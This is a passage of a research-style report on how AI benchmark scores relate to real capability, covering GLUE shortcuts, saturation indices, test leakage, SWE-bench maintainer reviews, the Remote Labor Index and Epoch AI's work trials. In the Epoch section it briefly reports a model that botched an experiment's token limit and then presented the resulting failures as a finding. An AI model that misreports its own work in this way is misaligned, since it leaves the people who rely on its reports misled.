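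*MarrBench* (2026) takes its tasks from older computer vision research, such as finding edges and outlining objects. Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score, 65.2 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each have 60.2. All three traced all 11 glands in a microscope image. Argon also found both defects in a photograph of a circuit board, but the other two missed a thin stray line of metal. All ten models tested did worse on real photographs than on computer-generated images. Argon averaged 40.8 on the photographs and 73.8 on the generated images. The two groups contain different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

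### Did researchers pick the tests that models fail?

A sceptic could object that these tests exist because models fail them, and that a test its designers keep making harder will always seem to show that machines can't see. Nobody would have published BabyVision if Gemini had scored 95%. Zhang's team writes that future versions of ActiveVision would need harder tasks if models become good enough at describing images.

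The objection is right that GPT-5.5's score of 10.6% on ActiveVision doesn't measure how often the model will misread an ordinary photograph, and the score can't show that progress in vision has slowed. A test made up entirely of dog breeds would similarly make human eyesight look terrible, and ImageNet, with its 120 breeds, had a slight bias of this kind when machines passed the human score.

But selection doesn't explain why the failures are so alike. Three separate teams found that models had trouble following lines, and Zhang's team drew its tasks from decades of research on human vision, which treats counting, tracing and comparing as basic operations. People found the questions easy, so unclear pictures or wrong answer keys didn't cause the low scores. And however the questions were chosen, a fixed set still allows a fair comparison between an older model and a newer one under the same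 conditions.

The same pattern appears in routine work. Roboflow (2026), which makes computer vision software, tests models on real images in five common tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon leads 65 models with 87.5% overall. In Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 100% on identifying what is in an image, but 71.6% on counting and 67.4% on marking where objects are. Kimi K3 scores 81.3%, 46.0% and 51.9% on the same tasks. Both models do best at identification, which is close to ImageNet's task of naming the main object. A shop could therefore rely on them more to identify what is on a shelf than to count how many items are left.

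## Tests of language understanding and how they stop being informative

In April 2018, researchers released GLUE, a test of how well computers understand English sentences. Language models passed the human score in little more than a year, and by January 2021 they had done the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. As on ImageNet, models got some of the answers right by using accidental patterns in the data.

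### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

Most earlier language systems did a single job. To reward general knowledge of English, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. A system's overall score is its average across the nine.

Four of the tasks involve inference. The system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. In MNLI, the largest of these tasks, the system can also answer that the premise contradicts the hypothesis or does neither.

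The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019. Most of the rise came with BERT, a transformer from Google trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on each task's labelled examples. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how well people did on the same tasks, to find out how much room for improvement was left. Crowd workers saw 20 examples of each task, then five of them answered each of up to 500 test questions per task. Their majority answers scored 87.1, only 3.2 points above the best model.

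The average hid large differences between tasks. At recognising questions with the same meaning, BERT scored 89.3% and people 80.4%. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had only 20 examples and a set of instructions. Nangia and Bowman couldn't find simple rules that explained the labels, so the instructions didn't fully match them. Part of BERT's lead probably came from learning how this dataset was labelled. Across the nine tasks, people led BERT by 6.6 points on all questions and by 10.2 points on questions where all five workers agreed. BERT's score fell from 80.5 to 68.5 when it had at most 500 training examples per task. On a task made from Winograd schemas, people scored 95.9%, while no model beat the 65% that comes from always giving the most common answer.

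*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept the format and chose harder tasks. In an example from Microsoft, the system reads that a child became immune to a disease and picks the more plausible of two causes. The best model started nearly 20 points behind people, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. The scores below come from *DeBERTa*, which presents the Microsoft model that closed the gap.

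| System | Developer | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 69 |
| RoBERTa | Facebook | 84.6 |
| T5 | Google | 89.3 |
| DeBERTa | Microsoft | 89.9 |
| People | | 89.8 |

In *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, Endicott reports that a Google system surpassed human performance on 5 January 2021 with a score of 90.2, and that Microsoft reached 90.3 the next day by combining several DeBERTa models. Microsoft acknowledged that people are extremely good at solving a new task with little or no demonstration, and suggested research on giving DeBERTa more of this ability.

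### Cues in the data

Researchers already knew that a system could do well on inference tasks without comparing the two sentences. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the hypothesis from each pair. It was right about 53% of the time on MNLI and 67% on SNLI, a similar dataset, compared with about a third for guessing.

The cues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The quickest way to write a false sentence is often to add a negation. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", a worker might write "Nobody is playing a guitar". Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" therefore became a sign of contradiction, whatever the premise was.

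Wang's team had taken precautions against this. GLUE includes a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 examples written by experts, on which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance. One of its pairs is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence implies the first but not vice versa, so counting negations won't help. However, results on the diagnostic set didn't count towards a system's ranking.

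Word overlap was another cue. In MNLI, if all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, the premise usually implies the hypothesis. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a challenge set, a test designed to expose one suspected weakness, from pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT scored about 84% on MNLI but did far worse than chance on these pairs.

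McCoy and colleagues then trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only random details of the training. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's ordinary questions. But on questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the correct answer is no, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The models had learned quite different rules despite their nearly identical MNLI scores.

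On a test of reasoning about arguments, BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao noticed that words such as "not" often indicated the right option. They added a negated copy of each question with the answer reversed, so that these words appeared equally often with right and wrong options. On the revised test, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

These experiments are strong evidence that the scores overstated what the models understood. They are less informative about ordinary use, because challenge sets consist of cases where the shortcut fails, and the shortcut often works in everyday text. McCoy's team also found that BERT did much better after training on examples like those in the challenge set, so the training data was a large part of the problem.

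### Four conditions for a sound test

Samuel Bowman, who helped to create both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and George Dahl of Google set out four conditions for a benchmark in their 2021 paper *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*

- A system that does well on the benchmark should also do well on the task in general, across the kinds of language the benchmark covers.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
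- The test should have enough questions, and hard enough ones, to detect small but real differences between systems.
- It should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward systems for having them.

Confirming a small difference near the top of a scale takes many questions. If SuperGLUE were a simple accuracy test and two models made their mistakes independently, showing with 95% confidence that 90.3% is better than 90.2% would take nearly 700,000 questions, whereas SuperGLUE's test of plausible causes has 500.

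Bowman and Dahl argued that most benchmarks of the time did not meet these conditions. They also doubted the popular remedy of keeping only questions that current models get wrong. This makes a test harder, but it can leave out abilities the models already have and fill the test with weaknesses specific to one model.

### The pattern across thousands of benchmarks

GLUE's short useful life was fairly typical. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that listed record scores. It then grouped the curves of record scores over time by shape, using only curves with at least five records over at least a year.

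| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and his colleagues concluded that many benchmarks had quickly approached saturation and that gains often came in unforeseen bursts. In language, large gains clustered around 2018 and 2019, when BERT appeared. But steady growth was about twice as common as a late burst, so the curves show a mix of sudden and gradual progress. They don't show how many ideas were responsible, because a single advance such as the transformer can produce years of steady gains as budgets grow.

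Besides slower progress and saturation, a flat curve can mean that researchers lost interest in a test. Ott's team had no reliable ceiling for most benchmarks, so they measured each gain against the total improvement recorded so far:

share of progress = (new record − previous record) ÷ (latest record − first record)

The formula shows when progress came, but not how large it was or how far the best system still was from a perfect score. Successive records of 60%, 70%, 78% and 80% give shares of 50%, 40% and 10% of the total gain, and so do records of 90%, 90.5%, 90.9% and 91%.

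The data also had gaps. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The team estimated that the website listed about a third of all record results, and missing records can make steady progress look sudden.

A year later, benchmark scores were flat while AI was progressing rapidly. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) describes a review of about 50 benchmarks and reports that scores on most of them barely improved in 2022. The best ImageNet score, for example, rose by 0.1 points. The review came out less than a month after GPT-4 was released.

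### An index of saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measure saturation by examining the five best scores on each of 60 language benchmarks, rather than the shape of a curve. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are just as close together but well below the ceiling, so a new method might separate them again.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in those scores. For a score s on a test with n questions:

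standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ √n)

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The index runs from 0 to 1, and Akhtar's team counts 0.7 or more as high saturation.

Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test with 10,000 questions. Dividing by the square root of the number of questions, which is 100, gives squared standard errors of 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.000475 and 0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 100 = 0.000651. Their sum is 0.001126, and its square root is 0.0336. R is the score gap divided by this figure, 0.02 ÷ 0.0336 = 0.60. The index is exp(−0.36), or about 0.70, which is barely high enough for the test to count as highly saturated.

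But the usual formula for a standard error divides by n, where the index divides by √n. With n, the gap in this example is six standard errors wide, far too large to be luck, and the index is practically zero. Akhtar's team used the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. As a result, the index can rate a test as highly saturated even when the test still separates the top models very well.

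On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. The count depends heavily on the formula. The team sorted benchmarks into five categories, from very low to very high saturation, and only 18% stayed in the same category when the formula used n instead of √n. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

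| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 |

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, leaving almost no room for improvement. LiveBench has a higher index, even though its top models scored only about 79%. The formula measures how close the models' scores are to each other, not how close they are to the maximum, so some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated.

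Akhtar's team also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. Hiding the test data made no clear difference, but only eight benchmarks had hidden test data, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, which is some evidence that expert authorship helps, although the crowdsourced ones were older on average. Larger tests were also less saturated, but this is partly because the saturation index falls as the standard error shrinks, and more questions mean a smaller standard error. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

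*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* first appeared in February 2026, and the team later revised it for ICML, a machine learning conference. The revision replaced VizWiz and MBPP with GLUE and FrontierMath in the list of benchmarks, but the totals of 29 and 14 and the percentages by age stayed the same. The paper doesn't explain why. The revision also defines saturation more cautiously. In February, a saturated benchmark was one on which future improvements "are not possible", whereas the revised version requires only that further improvements can't be distinguished statistically.

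### Construct validity

A test can separate models well and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Showing that a test is valid requires evidence that it covers the whole trait, predicts behaviour elsewhere, and agrees more with other tests of the same trait than with tests of different traits.

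This was hard with GLUE and SuperGLUE because they were meant to measure something very broad. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) points out that their creators presented them as general-purpose tests of language understanding, which suggests that success on a handful of English tasks is progress towards understanding language as a whole. The scores alone can't support that conclusion, and BERT's trouble with doctors and lawyers is a reason to doubt it.

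Many later benchmarks have the same weakness. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain, since they agreed only moderately on the papers that two people had read.

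Bean and colleagues give AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, as an example of the problem. Contestants can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't show how well it would handle the awkward numbers in real calculations.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to estimate ability separately from scores. He used the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. His model has two steps:

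ability = weight × log(model size) + error

task score = loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly a task depends on an ability. Each of the several abilities has its own weights and loadings. The error in the second line accounts for faulty questions and luck.

When model size was left out of the analysis, there was one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared and rose with model size. With size included, and scores converted to a scale that allows for guessing and the maximum possible score, there were three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns links them roughly to simple counting and parsing, to a feeling for meaning, and to keeping track of many steps. He concludes that the apparent general ability was largely a stand-in for size. But larger models may have more general ability, in which case a general factor should rise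 with size.

A good estimate of ability should also predict scores on new tasks. Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it. His average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the approach is promising but hasn't yet been shown to predict better than the alternatives.

### Leaked test questions

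Developers collect training text from the web, where benchmark questions and answers also circulate, so a model may have been trained on the questions later used to test it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy.

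Hiding the questions prevents this kind of leak, but scores can become inflated even without a leak. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers keep the methods that raise the score on a popular benchmark and drop the others, so over many years the methods come to fit that benchmark. This may be one reason the benchmarks with hidden questions in Akhtar's sample were about as saturated as the public ones.

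### When a full score means that models have the ability

A benchmark can also become saturated because models have learned to do what it tests. Akhtar's team calls saturation neutral in itself, and a spelling test isn't bad just because every adult passes it. High scores alone don't show whether models have learned the skill, so other evidence is needed.

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the best models scored above 90%. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones or become too closely fitted to them. The leading models did almost as well as before, so most of their high score reflected a real ability to solve such problems. Bean and colleagues agree that GSM8K is generally valid for school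 mathematics, though they think leaks probably contributed to the rise in scores. They are more doubtful that it tests logical reasoning in general.

New questions written in the same way can contain the same cues, however, so researchers also need to remove the cues and see whether the score drops. BERT failed this check on word overlap. RoBERTa did clearly better in 2020 experiments by Lifu Tu and colleagues, who found that such models had learned from the few training examples in which word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Without enough of these examples, the advantage disappeared.

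The number of task examples a model has seen also affects how to interpret its score. GPT-3 scored about 71 on SuperGLUE, roughly level with BERT, after seeing only a few dozen examples of each task. That is too few to learn much about the labellers' habits, so GPT-3's score is better evidence of general language ability than BERT's, unless the test questions were in GPT-3's training data.

If most of a model's remaining mistakes come from faulty questions, as may be the case for the highest scorers on MMLU, the model has probably learned what the test can measure. If the mistakes instead cluster in one kind of sentence, such as those with negations or swapped roles, the model still lacks part of the ability being tested.

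By these standards, the GLUE scores of 2019 overstated how well models understood sentences. Those models depended on thousands of labelled examples, failed when word overlap was misleading and couldn't solve Winograd schemas. Later models score over 90% on the schemas and understand short puzzle statements about as well as people do. They seem to have most of the ability that GLUE was supposed to measure, but this came some years after models first scored well on the test.

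## Test scores and accepted work in coding and freelance projects

Researchers can compare scores with practical use more directly in programming than in most language tests. The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of bugs from real software, so the software's maintainers can judge whether they would accept a model's fix. Since October 2025, another benchmark has allowed a similar comparison for freelance projects, some of which take a professional several days.

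### How SWE-bench Verified works

Users of open-source software report faults as "issues" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and submits it for review. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, either merges the patch into the software or asks for revisions.

The original SWE-bench (2023) built its test questions from issues that people had already resolved in 12 Python software projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch. In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. The human programmer fixed this by changing the end of a search pattern in two places.

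A computer marks each patch by running two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts only if it passes every test.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The 500 tasks they kept make up SWE-bench Verified. A model's score is the share of these tasks it solves.

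The score also depends on the scaffold, the program that lets a model read files, run commands and see the results. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the same models scored significantly higher after February 2026, when Epoch rebuilt its scaffold and test environment and changed its token limits. Epoch also deletes each project's later history from the test computer, because a model could otherwise look up the human-written fix.

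### What maintainers thought of the patches

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether patches that pass these tests are good enough to use. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one was from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one was from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

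METR showed the maintainers 265 patches that had passed the automatic tests and, as a check, 31 that had failed. In its main results, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

Reviewers can reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with acceptable patches for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

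After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the software. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and got similar results.

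The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the fault, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. How often they gave each reason varied between models.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests, out of 95 | What METR observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Starting point |
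| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable patches, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the fault |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | Few more acceptable patches, but many that failed only on quality instead of failing the tests |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | Mainly better code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |

Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on nine more issues than its predecessor, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. A user would still have benefited, because a working patch with poor style is easier to fix than one that doesn't work.

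METR doesn't conclude from the headline figure that models are unable to write acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The study also didn't compare models with people on equal terms, because each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally reads the maintainer's comments and tries again.

The evidence that acceptance rates rise more slowly than test scores is weak. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the estimate depends on which models and projects it includes.

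| Sample | Points per year by which the test score rose faster | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Record-setting models only | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |

In scikit-learn, accepted work seemed to improve faster than the test score, though that could easily be chance. The gap between test scores and accepted work appeared in all three projects.

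METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because contributors usually have to write tests for their changes. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% baseline and made the models look worse.

The repairs were also small, with the average human patch changing about 17 lines. In 2025 METR's own staff had reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 larger tasks, where human patches averaged more than 500 lines. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the patches METR examined was ready to merge.

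### Broken tests and leaked answers

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to be slowing, as the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular solution. In a task from pylint, a program that checks code for errors, the tests require a function called "get_annotation". The issue never mentions that name, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails. Other tests check for fixes that the task description leaves out. One human-written patch fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

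These flaws make models look worse than they are. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so if no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then have removed about 69% of the failures not caused by flawed tasks, which is very fast progress. But this calculation can't be right, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

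It probably did so partly from memory. The issues and their repairs are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task to test what they remembered. All three could reproduce human patches or exact details of the task descriptions for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the repaired search pattern for the Django usernames. Because GPT-5 knew the answers, OpenAI used another model to check whether it had given them away. The examples prove that the answers had leaked, but not how much the leaks raised any model's score.

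The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. But METR's standard was higher, since a patch can work and still be too badly written to merge. The sample is also small enough that the true rate of such issues could be almost a fifth.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken too, and withdraws its recommendation.

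Models must be passing many of the broken tasks, since a score of 80.3% would otherwise be impossible. Some of these tasks have tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair can pass. The engineers who reviewed the benchmark chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Coding scores can therefore be too low if tests reject good patches, and too high if models remember answers or tests accept bad patches. Nobody has measured these errors well enough to calculate a corrected score.

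### Developers who were slower with AI

A patch is useful to a developer if it saves time, but neither the tests nor the maintainers' verdicts measure that. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools save developers time. Sixteen developers worked on 246 issues in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each issue, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

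The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2 to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still thought it had saved 20%. The result also surprised METR, because leading models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

The maintainers' reviews make the trial's result somewhat less surprising. If half of the patches that pass the tests aren't good enough to merge, someone has to read them all and fix or rewrite the bad ones. The developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well and could often write the code quickly themselves, so a newcomer might have saved time where they didn't.

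METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join, and 30 to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR decided to change the design. The slowdown of early 2025 is good evidence about the tools of that time but weak evidence about those of late 2026. The gap between the time developers thought they had saved and the time they actually saved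 is a lasting reason to distrust surveys of AI users.

### Whole freelance projects

SWE-bench tasks are small and cover only programming. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, uses entire freelance projects. Its 240 projects cover 23 categories of work from the freelance marketplace Upwork, including architecture, video, audio, graphic design and data analysis. One project is to build an interactive dashboard about world happiness scores, and another is to make an animated advertisement for a tree care company.

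Most of the projects came from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project includes a written brief, the files the freelancer started with, and the finished product. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client or handling physical objects.

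An AI agent gets the project's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is accepted. No program could grade such varied work. Using human evaluators makes the test expensive to run, but it also means a model can't pass by satisfying a badly written automatic test.

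At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, such as videos that ended much too early. The table gives later scores from the newsletter Import AI (2026) and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Published | Projects completed to a professional standard |
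|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, but that ratio exaggerates the change because the starting score was so close to zero. The share of failures fell by about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. Progress sped up on either scale, and slightly more than half of the total gain in points came with the last model. Fable 5.2 scored 23 points higher than Fable 5.1, a jump too large to be explained by chance, since a score of 41.3% on 240 projects has a margin of error of about six points either way.

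The same upgrade had uneven effects on other tests of office work. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Anthropic reports a 20-point gain, from 31.4% for Fable 5.1 to 51.4% for Fable 5.2. On AA-Briefcase, which scores documents against a list of requirements, the score rose by less than five points, from 61.5% to 66.1%. Which model ranks first also depends on the grading method. Fable 5.2 meets more of the requirements than Opus 5.5, which scores 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead in an Elo rating based on comparing pairs of answers. Its 15-point Elo lead means it would win about 52% of the comparisons, so the two are practically level on that measure.

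Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers, because the index doesn't include clients who change their minds, answer questions and send work back. In a February 2026 review of benchmarks meant to track economic value, Epoch AI concluded that AI systems that score higher on them should also be more useful in practice, but that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation.

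### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work, where it knows what counts as good enough. The idea came from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his regular tasks to the best agents available in February 2026. The agents failed every task, though he expected this to change before the end of the decade.

The larger version began in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, much as an employee would. Epoch's graders then checked the work against a rubric listing the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

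In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average score of 65%. They stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for changes.

A person still had to check everything. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had trouble with design. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information into a graphic that it was hard to read.

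In November, Hong repeated the test with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

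The 17-point gap is a reason not to choose a model by its index score, but the index still has some use. In October GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were within two points of each other on the index, according to Lee, and they did equally well on Epoch's work. The test also has only 11 tasks, so a 50-point difference between two models on one task moves their averages 4.5 points apart.

A model can average 82% on task rubrics even if there is no task an employer could hand over to it completely. If a task has ten essential requirements and the model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time when that chance is 65%, 14% of the time when it is 82%, and 82% of the time when it is 98%. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but a model's rubric score can still rise a long way before anyone can stop checking its work.

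### Whether the gap is closing

When the tasks stay the same, models seem to be doing a growing share of them well enough for people to accept the work. The clearest evidence is the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators have judged much the same projects by the same standard since 2025. The index is a test, though, and doesn't show that clients are buying this work.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks makes the remaining gap look larger. If Epoch had kept the task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been 68% over 12 tasks instead of 65% over 11.

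The best evidence for a constant gap between test scores and acceptance comes from software repairs, where METR couldn't establish whether the gap was narrowing or widening. But the newest model it studied dates from September 2025, more than a year before Fable 5.2, and the benchmark's scores have since become hard to interpret. METR could learn more by asking the same maintainers to review new models' patches for the same 95 issues, if it could rule out that the models had memorised the human repairs.

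The evidence best fits a gap that is moving to new tasks. Models have begun to produce acceptable work where the instructions are clear and the result is easy to judge, such as a simple chart. They now fail mostly at work that depends on judgment, such as designing an experiment or deciding which finding matters. Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the human standard on one task after another, and people to hand over each task as that happens. If so, the economic effects will depend less on the average score than on how many tasks AI can do to that standard.

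## Medical imaging, from test accuracy to clinical use

Image classifiers matched radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, on some tests by 2017. That was years before AI agents could complete freelance projects, so radiology provides almost a decade of evidence about what happens after a model reaches a specialist's score.

### Hinton's forecast and CheXNet

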